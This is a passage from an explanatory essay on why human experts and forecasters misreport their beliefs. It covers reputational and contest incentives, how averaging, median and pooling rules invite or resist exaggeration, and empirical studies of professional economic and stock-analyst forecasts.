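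The second concerns the evaluators. Reporters lied more when 80% of cores were blue than when 60% were, so a "blue" report was weaker evidence of what they had seen. Evaluators should therefore have put less weight on whether the report matched the core, but they put more. When a "blue" report turned out wrong, their average estimate of the probability that the urn was informative was 35% in the 60% treatment and 30% in the 80% treatment. Evaluators who knew how reporters were behaving would have said 40% and 44%. Meloso and colleagues show that the pattern fits people who treat a correct report as truthful and an incorrect one as a lie. This mistake made lying less profitable, though it was still profitable in the 80% treatment.

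In further sessions, a computer played the evaluator. When it was programmed to treat every report as truthful, the share of truthful plans rose to about two-thirds in the 60% treatment and hardly changed in the 80% treatment. When it started neutral and adjusted with experience, reporters behaved much as they had with human evaluators. Reporters seem to have been more honest when they could count on being believed, provided honesty was in their interest.

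Meloso and colleagues advise firms to trust experts more when the subject is more uncertain, and to make experts' past accuracy more visible to clients. A rare disaster is far from uncertain in their sense, because the public is already nearly sure it won't happen. And if the outcome will never be observed, firms can't show clients how accurate the expert was.

### Exaggerating to win a contest

Forecasters sometimes compete for a prize that goes only to whoever comes closest. In a well-known forecasting survey run by *The Wall Street Journal*, for instance, the winner typically gets a write-up. Ottaviani and Sørensen model such a contest with a very large number of forecasters, each with their own private signal. A forecaster wins by being exactly right, but has to share the prize with everyone else who is. The aim is therefore to maximize

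(probability of being right) ÷ (number of rivals who would also be right).

The forecaster in the example, with a signal of 6 and a public expectation of 2, would honestly forecast 4. The probability of being right peaks there, so a small move in either direction hardly changes it. But the number of rivals falls steadily as forecasts move away from 2, because everyone gives some weight to the public information. The forecaster therefore gains more than they lose by forecasting slightly above 4.

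The forecaster's best report depends on what the rivals do. If they all report honestly, it is 6, the raw signal. If they all report their raw signals, their reports no longer crowd around 2, and the best report is the honest 4. The equilibrium lies in between. With equal precisions, everyone gives their signal a weight of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, instead of the honest 0.5, so this forecaster reports 4.47.

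In Laster and colleagues' model of publicity-seeking forecasters, everybody has the same beliefs and forecasts spread out at random. In the contest, forecasters exaggerate in the direction of their private information, so the exaggeration is reversible. Someone who knows the rule can recover the signal of 6 from a forecast of 4.47 by subtracting 2, dividing by 0.618 and adding 2. The contest's forecasts are therefore misleading at face value but contain all the forecaster's information, whereas forecasts under reputational cheap talk are right on average but permanently lose some of it.

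Experts exaggerate because the prize is winner-take-all, not simply because they have rivals. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts who care about their relative reputations, but are not competing for such a prize, behave as they would alone, as long as their signals are independent.

### Combining the two motives

Most forecasters presumably want both to seem well informed and to win. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two payoffs, with a number θ for the strength of the concern for reputation relative to the desire to win. If the signal has precision τ and the public information has precision ν, forecasts are honest only when

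θ = ½ × τν / (τ + ν).

Forecasters exaggerate when θ is below this value and shade their forecasts towards the public view when it is above. If θ reaches τ(τ + ν)/2ν, forecasts stop revealing the signal, and beyond that point only coarse messages can be credible. When the two precisions are equal, forecasters are honest only if θ is exactly a quarter of this upper limit. The forecaster with a signal of 6 would then report as follows.

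| Concern for reputation, as a share of the upper limit | Weight on the signal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure contest) | 0.62 | 4.47 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| 3/4 | 0.21 | 2.83 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 2 |

In this model, forecasters still shade their forecasts even though the audience expects it. Moving further towards 2 to look better informed now also reduces a forecaster's chance of winning, and this stops the progressive shift that made honest forecasting break down before. As in the pure contest, an observer who knows θ and the precisions can work out the forecaster's signal from the forecast.

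In this model, the mixture of prizes and career rewards that produces honest forecasts depends on the question, so it would be hard for an employer to set one mixture that works for many questions at once. If a forecaster is honest when private and public information are equally precise, the same mixture will lead them to exaggerate when the public information is four times as precise. They will give their private signal a weight of 0.28 instead of the correct 0.20.

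### Not wanting to seem biased

Experts also want to seem impartial. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that this desire can stop an honest adviser from telling the truth when a biased adviser would say the same thing. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

In the model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser has a noisy signal of it. A good adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, while a bad adviser always wants the decision-maker to believe the truth is 1. The decision-maker doesn't know which kind of adviser they have. They hear the adviser's message, act, learn the truth and revise their opinion of the adviser, then consult the same adviser on a second question. The good adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants the decision-maker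 to listen to her on that second question.

Suppose 1 means "the river is dangerous", and the council thinks its adviser is equally likely to be unbiased or an alarmist. An unbiased adviser reports her signal, which is right three-quarters of the time, while an alarmist always warns of danger. If the adviser warns of danger and is wrong, the council's confidence that she is unbiased falls from 50% to 20%. If she is right, it still falls, to 43%, because an alarmist is more likely than an unbiased adviser to give a warning when the river is dangerous. If she says the river is safe, the council's confidence rises to 100%, even if the town then floods.

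An honest adviser with an alarming signal therefore has to choose between helping the council now and being believed later. If the present decision matters enough to her, she gives the warning. If later decisions matter much more, Morris proves that the advice conveys no information. Honest advisers start to suppress warnings, which makes a warning stronger evidence of bias, so alarmists become reluctant to give them too. Everyone then gives reassurances, so the council has no reason to believe them. Morris notes that this total failure occurs only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which offers some comfort about catastrophes, provided that the adviser recognizes the decision in front of her as the important one.

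An honest expert is tempted to shade a forecast away from whichever bias the audience suspects. Where people suspect experts of alarmism, the expert is tempted to understate the risk. Where they suspect experts of serving the industry whose risks are in question, an expert who thinks the risk is small is tempted to overstate it. These examples apply Morris's model to a subject he did not discuss, and the model cannot show how many experts fear either suspicion. It suggests that an expert's caution may be a reaction to the audience's suspicions rather than to the evidence. The pressure can also reverse. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, identify circumstances in which unbiased experts take the "incorrect" position to protect their reputations.

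Audiences may still have reason to ask who is biased, because Morris finds two benefits that offset some or all of the lost information. Biased advisers moderate their advice to protect their reputations, and the decision-maker learns whom to trust. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss. Honesty is also easier to sustain if the adviser values telling the truth for its own sake, or can prove afterwards what her evidence was. The model fits best where advice rests on an expert's judgment, which nobody else can check.

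An audience may suspect both biases at once. Morris finds that an honest adviser can then tell the truth if only two messages are possible, because neither suggests bias more than the other. When more messages are possible, he expects reports to cluster in the middle. An expert who thought a disaster 40% likely would lower the number to avoid sounding alarmist, and one who thought it 0.1% likely would raise it to avoid sounding captured. Their published figures could be close together even though one credence was 400 times the other.

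## How do experts game a rule that combines their numbers?

In the models so far, the decision-maker interprets each report in light of the adviser's motives. People who run expert panels often simply take everyone's numbers at face value and combine them with a formula. In *Learning from Experts*, a survey of research on expert advice, Valsecchi (2018) notes that work on how to use experts' probabilities usually assumes the experts are honest. The game-theoretic work doesn't, but the two literatures have had little contact. How much an expert can gain by misreporting depends heavily on the formula.

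Suppose the five experts on a panel have credences of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% in a flood. Each wants the panel's combined figure to be as close as possible to their own credence, perhaps because they think their colleagues are mistaken. They know roughly what the others think, and none of them has a stake in whether the town builds defences.

### Averaging rewards exaggeration

If all five are honest, the average is 9.6%. The expert at 30% thinks this is far too low and can raise it to 23.6% by reporting 100%. The expert at 10%, who was almost satisfied with 9.6%, now wants to pull the average down. So do the other three, and all four report zero. The average is then 100%/5 = 20%. Four experts think 20% is too high but can't report less than zero, and the fifth thinks it is too low but can't report more than 100%, so this is an equilibrium.

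Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging has only one equilibrium result, and that nearly everyone reaches it by reporting 0% or 100%. For five equally weighted experts, the result is the median of nine numbers: their five credences, plus 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which are the averages when one, two, three or four experts report 100% and the rest report zero. When the risk is small, this favours the most worried expert. If the highest credence on the panel were 15% instead of 30%, that expert could report 75% and get a combined figure of exactly 15%, and the other four couldn't lower it because they would already be reporting zero.

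The exaggeration stops only because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, 2015) studied panels whose members have private information and known biases. They found that without a limit on reports, each side would keep exaggerating to offset the other's exaggeration. One of their real-world examples is LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark based on banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow. The banks had a stake in the benchmark, and charges that they had manipulated it led to large settlements.

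LIBOR was a trimmed average, which leaves out the highest and lowest estimates. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) showed in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* that trimming mostly doesn't deter exaggeration, though people often assume it does. Suppose the council drops the highest and lowest of the five reports and averages the other three. Honest reports would give 5.7%. In equilibrium, the experts at 1%, 2% and 5% all report zero, the expert at 10% reports 30%, and the expert at 30% reports 100%. Dropping the 100% and one of the zeros leaves two zeros and the 30%, which average 10%. Trimming changes which expert gets the result they want, but four of the five still report an extreme and the fifth reports three times their credence.

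Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students in Cyprus, who chose a number from 1 to 100 in groups of five. Each student had a target and earned more the closer the group's number came to it. Under plain averaging, the group's number was on average 4.6 away from the equilibrium prediction and 8.5 away from what honest votes would have produced. With the top and bottom votes trimmed, the distances were 6.3 and 9.4. The students could see one another's targets and watch the votes change in real time, which must have made strategic voting easier than it would be on most expert panels. But under both rules the group's number was closer on average to the equilibrium prediction than to the honest result, and trimming made students with extreme targets only slightly more honest.

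### Why the median is different

If the council drops two reports at each end, only the middle one remains, and nobody on the panel can gain by lying. The median of the honest reports is 5%. The expert at 30% would like a higher figure, but any report above 5%, even 100%, leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 5% lowers it. Similarly, the experts at 1% and 2% would like a lower figure but can only raise it. The expert at 5% already has the result they want.

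This argument holds whatever the others report, so honesty is a best strategy even for an expert who can't predict their reports. Other equilibria exist. If all five experts reported 40%, for example, no single expert could shift the median, but it is hard to see why they would all do that. In the Cyprus experiment, the results of groups using the median were on average only 2.3 away from the honest result.

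The argument relies on experts having single-peaked preferences, meaning each has a favourite result and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median can't be manipulated under this condition. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified the other rules with this property. If a rule that can't be manipulated treats all experts alike and returns any figure they all agree on, it must take the median of their reports together with some fixed numbers, one fewer than there are experts. Later writers call these numbers "phantom voters". Without a restriction such as single-peakedness, a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite implies that the only rule nobody can manipulate is one that always follows the same person.

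A cautious council can therefore lean towards the more worried experts without giving them a reason to exaggerate. With five experts there are four phantoms. Setting two at 0% and two at 100% gives the ordinary median. Setting one at 0% and three at 100% gives the second-highest report, which is 10% for this panel, and reporting honestly is still a best strategy.

Moulin's theorem also helps to explain what goes wrong with averaging. Renault and Trannoy's formula is a median with phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the council announced that it would use that formula, the experts could report their credences honestly and the result would still be 20%. Averaging also gives 20%, but four experts report zero and one reports 100%, so the council learns very little about what anybody thinks.

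### Geometric pooling and the power of zero

Statisticians often prefer to combine probabilities by multiplying them. In geometric pooling, the council multiplies the five probabilities of a flood and takes the fifth root, then does the same for the probabilities of no flood. It then rescales the two results to add up to 100%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Honest reports from the panel would give 5.2%.

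If one expert reports zero, the product for "flood" is zero and so is the combined figure, even if the other four say 99%. If another expert responds by reporting 100%, the product for "no flood" is also zero and the formula gives no answer.

If the others were honest, an expert at 1% who wants the combined figure to be 1% could get it by reporting about 1 in 490,000, without going as far as zero. The expert at 30% could likewise get 30% by reporting 99.99%. Since odds have no upper or lower limit, the two could keep responding to each other with more extreme reports indefinitely, as Rausser and colleagues would expect.

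The council could stop this by refusing reports below 0.01% or above 99.99%. Renault and Trannoy's result would then apply to the log odds, and the table compares the resulting equilibrium with those under the other rules.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Reports in equilibrium, from the least to the most worried expert | Result in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.6% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100% | 20% |
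| Average without the highest and lowest | 5.7% | 0, 0, 0, 30%, 100% | 10% |
| Geometric pool with limits | 5.2% | 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 99.94%, 99.99% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 5% |

Under geometric pooling, the expert whose credence is 10% ends up reporting 99.94%. The result also depends on where the council sets the limits on reports. If it allowed reports as low as one in ten million, and equally close to 100%, the equilibrium result would be 5%.

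### From one number to a whole distribution

A council may want to know how high floodwater might rise, as well as whether there will be a flood. Each expert then gives a probability for every possible height. Taking the median separately for each height doesn't work, because the medians may not add up to 1. If one expert is certain the water will reach 1 metre, another 2 metres and a third 3 metres, the median probability is zero for all three heights.

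Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms*, solve this by combining cumulative probabilities. They ask each expert for the probability that the water will stay at or below 1 metre, 2 metres and so on, and take the median at each level. In the example, the combined probability is zero for 1 metre and 100% for 2 metres, so the panel's answer is 2 metres.

Laraki and Varloot call a rule "level-strategyproof" if no expert can, by misreporting, bring the combined probability at any level closer to their own. They prove that every such rule applies Moulin's formula at each level, with phantoms that never decrease from one level to the next. Such a rule protects the council from misreporting if its decision depends on the chance of passing some danger point, even if no one knows in advance which point will matter. Their examples are volcanic eruptions and irreversible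 warming, where paying experts for accuracy may be impossible because the outcome is too distant or too terrible.

The protection doesn't extend to events that depend on more than whether the water passes a single level, such as "the water rises to either 1 metre or 3 metres". Laraki and Varloot show that if the combined probability of every event has to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, the rule must be a weighted average. Experts can manipulate any weighted average that doesn't give all the weight to one person.

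### What the median ignores

The median does not depend on how far the outer experts are from the middle. If the expert at 30% inspected the flood wall, found a crack and moved to 90%, the average of the honest reports would rise from 9.6% to 21.6%, but the median would still be 5%. The council would want to know about the crack, and the median would give no sign of it.

This loss is hard to avoid because it is also why the median gives experts no reason to misreport. A rule that responded to the difference between 30% and 90% would give an expert whose credence is 30% a reason to report 90%. Under any of Moulin's rules, an expert whose report is above the result can change the result only by reporting a number below it.

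Laraki and Varloot object to a related feature of the median, which they call a lack of diversity. If two experts are certain of one outcome and a third is certain of another, the median gives the third expert's outcome a probability of zero. Their proposed alternative, the "proportional-cumulative", would give it one third. With five equally weighted experts, its phantoms are at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so for the flood panel it gives 20%, the same as strategic averaging but with honest reports. A worried minority has more influence on it than on the median, though raising a report from 30% to 90% would still not change the result. Whether 20% is a better summary than 5% depends on whether the most worried expert knows something the others don't, which no formula can determine from the five numbers alone.

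### Lying to gain weight

Some panels give more weight to members who have forecast well in the past. Experts may then misreport to increase their future weight, even if they don't care what the panel concludes today. *Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (Bayarri and DeGroot, 1989) analyses experts who know that the decision-maker will update their weights after seeing the outcome.

Suppose the five experts start with equal weights. Once it's known whether a flood came, the council multiplies each expert's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is the same as applying Bayes' rule to five competing theories. But if the others are honest, an expert whose credence is 1%, 2% or 5% maximizes their expected weight by reporting zero. An expert at 10% does so by reporting 10.7%, and one at 30% by reporting 44%.

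An expert gains or loses weight depending on how their report compares with their colleagues' reports. If the flood comes, the expert at 5% will lose weight to more worried colleagues anyway, so it makes sense to report a lower number and gain as much weight as possible if the year stays dry. The expert at 30% stands to gain most if the flood comes, and so reports a higher number. Forecasters competing for a prize exaggerate for a similar reason.

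The gains are small. The expert at 30% raises their expected weight only from 29.6% to 30.2%. Reporting zero is also dangerous, because if the flood comes the expert's weight falls to zero and stays there. Bayarri and DeGroot identified the only ways of valuing weight that make honesty optimal in every case, which *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) describes as logarithmic. For example, an expert might care about the logarithm of the ratio of their weight to their colleagues' combined weight. The council's update adds the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened and subtracts a term that depends only on the colleagues, so the expert in effect faces a logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper. There is no particular reason to think real experts value influence this way.

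The council can instead change how it updates the experts' weights. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, considered experts who want the highest expected weight before any rescaling. If the council cuts each weight in proportion to the distance between report and outcome, all five members of the flood panel will report zero, as a single adviser would under the same penalty, and every rule in the table will give zero or the lowest figure it allows. If the council uses the squared distance, as in Brier's rule, honesty is optimal again. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined American opinion polls, rated pollsters mainly by absolute error at the time.

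Experts may also look further ahead than the next update. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) shows that a rule keeps all such experts honest if and only if, for each future round, an expert who cared only about being selected in that round would be honest under the rule.

### When only the threshold matters

The conclusions about averages and medians assumed that each expert wants the combined figure to match their own credence. An expert who respects their colleagues might not want this, because the colleagues' reports are evidence too. Louis and colleagues cite Austen-Smith and Banks's finding that jurors who all want the correct verdict may still have reason to vote against their own opinion. The median's guarantee doesn't cover experts whose preferred figure depends on what the others know.

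Other experts may care only about what the council does. Suppose the council will act if the combined figure exceeds 7%, and all five experts agree with that threshold. The experts at 10% and 30% then want the council to act, and the other three don't.

Without limits on reports, averaging becomes even easier to exploit. A single report of 100% produces an average of at least 20%, so any one expert can trigger action and nobody can block it. Under geometric pooling, the expert at 1% no longer has any reason to report more than zero, and a single report of zero blocks action unless another expert reports 100%, which makes the formula undefined.

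Under the median, the council acts only if at least three of the five experts want it to, and honesty is still a best strategy, though no longer the only sensible one. The expert at 5% could report zero without affecting the decision, but the published median would fall to 2%. The median is therefore less trustworthy than the decision, and could mislead anyone who later used it for a decision with a different threshold. Reporting zero would be risky if the experts didn't know the threshold. If it were 3%, a median of 2% would prevent action that the expert at 5% wanted.

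Misreporting can change even the decision if experts disagree with the council about when to act. Suppose the expert at 5% thinks the council underrates the damage and would act on any risk above 4%. An honest report would leave the median at 5%, too low for the council to act, so the expert reports 8%, which raises the median to 8% and leads the council to act. Moulin's theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that experts will reveal the result they want, and this expert wants a result above their credence.

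## Do professional forecasters publish what they believe?

Researchers can see what a forecaster published but not what the forecaster believed. A wrong forecast doesn't show that the forecaster misreported, because honest forecasters are often wrong, so researchers look for errors that follow a pattern. If forecasters use their information well and report honestly, nothing they knew at the time will help predict their errors, because they would already have allowed for it. Predictable errors therefore mean that forecasters either misjudged the evidence or published something other than their best estimate. To tell which, researchers need a pattern that an incentive would produce but an honest mistake would not.

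Economic forecasts suit this work because decades of them are on record, along with the outcomes. Most predict a quantity, such as growth, so they are only indirect evidence about how experts state probabilities.

### Private news and public news

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters predict the American economy every quarter. They tend to revise their forecasts too much, so when one raises a forecast, the outcome usually falls short of the new figure.

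Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, asked which kind of news the forecasters overreact to. A forecaster who wants to stand out should give too much weight to private information, such as the output of their own model, and too little to information that everybody has. A forecaster who simply overreacts to news should overreact to both. For public information, Gemmi and Valchev used the previous quarter's consensus (the average forecast), which the survey publishes before the next round. They then estimated

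outcome − forecast = α + β₁ × (revision since last quarter) + β₂ × (last quarter's consensus − own forecast last quarter).

If forecasters are honest and efficient, β₁ and β₂ should both be zero. If they want to stand out, β₁ should be negative and β₂ positive. Across 15 variables forecast three quarters ahead, β₂ was always positive, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93, and β₁ was negative for 13. For real GDP growth, β₁ was −0.34 and β₂ was 0.57. For revisions of the same size, actual growth minus the new forecast was therefore 0.57 points higher on average when the last consensus was a percentage point above the forecaster's own earlier figure than when the two agreed. The forecaster should have moved further towards the consensus.

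Forecasters also gave too little weight to the latest official data on most variables, but they underweighted it less than they did the consensus. This fits a wish to stand out, because the consensus is direct evidence of what rivals will say.

Forecasters who also publish under their own names seem to send the survey the same numbers, even though its anonymity should remove any reason to show off. When the European Central Bank asked members of its own anonymous panel whether they prepared a new forecast for it, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest existing forecast.

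Careless reporting could produce the same signs. Suppose everybody believes in both quarters that growth will be 2%, but one forecaster carelessly writes 2.5% in the second. An upward revision then goes with a forecast that is too high, which makes β₁ negative. If the slip came in the first quarter instead, the forecaster would revise down by half a point to a good forecast. A negative β₁ alone would wrongly predict an error in that case, so β₂ must be positive and the same size to cancel it. Gemmi and Valchev got nearly the same β₂ after discarding outliers more strictly, but this removes only the large slips. Such simple noise is probably not the whole explanation, though, because β₂ was larger in magnitude than β₁ for all 15 variables.

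### Forecasts without an audience

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board forecast many of the same variables as private forecasters. They prepare their forecasts for the committee that sets interest rates, and the Board keeps them confidential for five years. The staff see the same public news as private forecasters but have no clients to attract. If private forecasters' errors come from competing for attention, the staff should not make them.

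Gemmi and Valchev found that they mostly don't. For industrial production, β₂ was 0.01 in the staff's forecasts and 0.79 in the private ones. The exceptions are government consumption, where the staff showed both errors, and consumer prices, where the staff's β₂ was 1.11, higher than the private forecasters' 0.68. The comparison is also less precise than it looks, because Gemmi and Valchev kept only the staff's last forecast of each quarter, against about 40 private ones. For real GDP, the staff's β₂ was 0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, which is consistent with zero but also less than two standard errors from the private forecasters' 0.57.

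The Board's staff have a different audience from private forecasters, but they also produce one forecast together. Discussion may remove some of the noise in each person's information that a forecaster working alone would have trusted. The comparison therefore favours the strategic explanation, but private forecasters may still believe what they publish.

### Estimating the unpublished beliefs

Gemmi and Valchev then estimated what forecasters would have reported if they had been honest. They assumed that each forecaster minimizes the expected value of

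(forecast − outcome)² − λ × (forecast − average forecast)².

A forecaster with a λ of zero cares only about accuracy, while one with a positive λ gives up some accuracy to be further from the crowd. The estimates of λ averaged about 0.7, and the estimate for real GDP was 0.47.

On these estimates, forecasters disagree much less than they appear to. According to the working paper's introduction, true disagreement is 20–80% lower than reported disagreement, but the paper's reductions for individual variables range from 18% for business investment to 98% for government consumption. Disagreement here appears to mean the variance of the forecasts, which makes the differences look larger than standard deviations would. For real GDP, the variance falls from 0.92 to 0.41, but the standard deviation falls by only a third, from 0.96 to 0.64 percentage points.

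However, this strategic exaggeration makes the consensus forecast 30–100% more precise, according to the paper's introduction. In the detailed results, honest reporting would raise the consensus's average squared error by 26% to 275% (47% for real GDP).

Distorted forecasts can help somebody who averages many of them, even though they harm somebody who relies on one. In the earlier growth example, where public and private information are equally reliable, an honest forecaster gives the private signal a weight of 0.5, while one competing for a prize gives it 0.618. This raises each forecast's expected squared error by about 6%, from 2 to 2.11. But if there are many forecasters with independent signals, their private errors cancel out in the average, and the remaining error comes from relying too much on the public figure. The exaggerated forecasts rely on it less, so the expected squared error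 of their average is 0.58 instead of 1.

The published version, *Biased surveys* (2026), reports the same pattern and further tests that support the strategic explanation, though its abstract gives no percentages. All the estimates depend on the assumption that forecasters process information rationally, so that any excess weight on private information must be deliberate. If forecasters sincerely overrate their private information, the disagreement among their published forecasts reflects real differences in belief.

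### The case for overconfidence

A forecaster who competes for a prize and one who is overconfident can publish the same forecast. In the growth example, the honest forecast was 4% and the contestant's was 4.47%. A forecaster who thinks the private signal has a standard deviation of 1.57 points, when it is really 2, also reports 4.47%, but believes it. Broer and Kohlhas show in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that this equivalence is general. Contests and simple overconfidence lead to the same forecasting rule, which puts too much weight on private information and uses everything else efficiently.

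Broer and Kohlhas favour overconfidence as an explanation, but think the simple version is incomplete. Using inflation forecasts from the same American survey between 1970 and 2020, they regressed forecasters' errors on one public statistic at a time. Forecasters seemed to overreact to some, such as past inflation, and underreact to others, such as the unemployment rate. Neither a contest nor simple overconfidence would produce this mixture.

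They attribute this to forecasters overrating their own information, both absolutely and compared with other people's. A forecaster who thinks her rivals are poorly informed will dismiss the consensus as noise. But she will also expect them to change their minds only slightly, so when the consensus moves, she infers that something large has happened. The first effect makes her underreact, the second makes her overreact, and either can be stronger.

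Broer and Kohlhas find that inflation forecasters overreact to the consensus, while Gemmi and Valchev find that they underreact. The findings differ because Broer and Kohlhas's regression used the level of last quarter's consensus, and Gemmi and Valchev's used the gap between that consensus and the forecaster's own earlier forecast. When Gemmi and Valchev reran Broer and Kohlhas's regression with the gap instead of the level, the mixed results became uniformly positive. They argue that the level is misleading because it is correlated with the forecaster's earlier forecast, which the regression leaves out. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a measure of the weight forecasters put on the consensus. Still, an honest and efficient forecaster's errors should not be predictable from the level either, so Broer and Kohlhas have found a defect in the forecasts, whatever its cause.

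Broer and Kohlhas also have more direct evidence of overconfidence. Inflation fell within forecasters' 95% intervals only 72–85% of the time, depending on the method of calculation. But forecasters might publish narrower intervals than their beliefs warrant, to impress clients. Their other evidence, from a survey of company managers in New Zealand, is harder to explain this way. The managers' answers implied that they thought their own inflation expectations about 45% more accurate than other people's, and they presumably have little to gain from a reputation as inflation forecasters.

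Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, measured public news differently. The survey's questionnaire prints the latest official figures beside the boxes where forecasters enter their predictions, so forecasters can hardly miss them. They compared 14 of these figures with what each forecaster had previously expected, to separate the part of each revision due to public news from a remainder that mostly reflects private information. Forecasters usually underreacted to the public news, but they overreacted to the remainder on almost every variable. They also stayed too close to their own earlier forecasts on every variable.

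A model of honest but overconfident forecasters reproduced these patterns well. It implied that forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. A factor of two would lead the forecaster in the example to predict 5.2% instead of 4%. But Adam and colleagues assumed honesty rather than testing it, and accept that a wish to stand out could also explain why forecasters rely so heavily on private information.

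Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) found that overconfidence combined with a persistent bias also fits long-run inflation forecasts, whose errors can go uncorrected for years. This is weak evidence that forecasters publish what they believe, since a prediction that nobody can check for years is unlikely to bring them much publicity.

### What would separate the two

More regressions on the same forecasts are unlikely to settle the dispute. Changing forecasters' incentives without changing their information would help, for example by paying a randomly chosen group for accuracy on a second, confidential forecast. Strategic forecasters should then move towards the consensus, while overconfident ones should give the same forecast again.

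*Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes an experiment within a monthly survey of German financial experts. Before making a new growth forecast, a random subset of the experts learn what share of their peers gave a lower forecast than they did last time. An expert who wants to stand out, and learns that they were in the middle, has a reason to move away from the others. Such a move would be hard to explain as honest learning. Movement towards the crowd would be ambiguous, because experts may also treat their peers' opinions as evidence about growth.

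In an experiment with experts in 135 countries, Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke, in *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that information about peers had a sizable effect on the experts' economic expectations. It also changed their recommendations for monetary policy, which suggests that at least some of them had changed their minds and not just their published figures.

### Publicity

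Researchers who can't run an experiment can compare forecasters whose jobs reward different things. Laster and colleagues did this with 20 years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip, an American survey that names its participants. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closer to it.

Ashiya (2009) pointed out in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* that this confirms only half of the theory. If forecasters give up accuracy for publicity, the bolder groups should also be less accurate. Ashiya tested both halves on 26 years of economic growth forecasts from 53 Japanese institutions. Research institutions gain most from favourable coverage, while trading companies use their forecasts only for internal planning and so resemble the Federal Reserve's staff.

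Research institutions did make the most extreme forecasts. For the coming year, trading companies' forecasts were the least extreme and the most accurate. Research institutions' forecasts were the least accurate, but not by a statistically significant margin. The groups differed more clearly in their forecasts for the coming year than for the current one. Ashiya expected this because half of the current year's growth is already known by December and the press takes little interest in the rest. The comparison isn't conclusive, since research institutions may attract overconfident people, but overconfidence alone doesn't explain why the differences were clearer for the year that interests the press more.

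Ashiya used the same data to test two other motives. The first is that forecasters lean towards what their employers want. If so, banks and securities firms should be more optimistic about growth than research institutions, which have less at stake. But research institutions were the most optimistic, and banks were relatively pessimistic about the coming year. The second is that able forecasters depart from the consensus to show their confidence. If so, bold forecasts should be more accurate, but they were less accurate, even among forecasters in the same industry.

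Bold forecasts can still contain information. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2021), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, found that skew in forecasts of American economic data helped to predict how the official figure would differ from expectations. We would expect this if some forecasters depart from the crowd when they know something others don't, but it doesn't show whether they exaggerate.

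Political loyalty may also affect what forecasters publish. Aeimit Lakdawala, an economist at Wake Forest University, and colleagues linked nearly 40 years of named forecasts in *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey to the forecasters' party affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican-leaning economists predicted stronger growth than Democrats did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They may have wanted to help their party, but they may equally have believed its policies would work.

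### Career stage

The theory of reputational cheap talk predicts that novices will be more cautious than veterans. Lamont (2002) tested this in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* and found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. If veterans were bolder only because they were better informed, their accuracy should have improved. The result therefore suggests that veterans exaggerate, whether or not novices are cautious. The exaggeration may not be deliberate, because confidence may grow faster than skill with age.

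A change of employer is a better test in one respect, since it can suddenly make an experienced person's position insecure. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that stock analysts herd strongly in their earnings forecasts after such a move, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. A new job seems unlikely to suddenly reduce an analyst's overconfidence, but it may leave them with less private information for a while, in which case they would be right to rely more on other people's forecasts.

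### One analyst, two audiences

Stock analysts offer an unusually good way to detect dishonesty because they publish both a recommendation to buy or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, reasoned that an analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both, while one who is trying to influence people will adapt each to its audience. Small investors tend to follow recommendations, while large investors pay more attention to earnings forecasts and can see when these are wrong. Managers like favourable recommendations but modest earnings forecasts that the company can beat.

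Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that many analysts issued overly favourable recommendations alongside less optimistic forecasts. This pattern was related to conflicts of interest, such as working for a bank that had helped to sell the company's shares. It is stronger evidence of strategy than anything in the growth forecasts, because simple overconfidence or optimism would not make the same analyst enthusiastic in one statement and restrained in the other.

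The Weather Channel also published forecasts that overconfidence cannot easily explain. Bickel and Kim found that it overstated the chance of rain, whereas an overconfident forecaster would push low probabilities towards zero. The weather was not too hard to predict either, if Silver is right that the National Weather Service's probabilities were reliable.

### A test for herding

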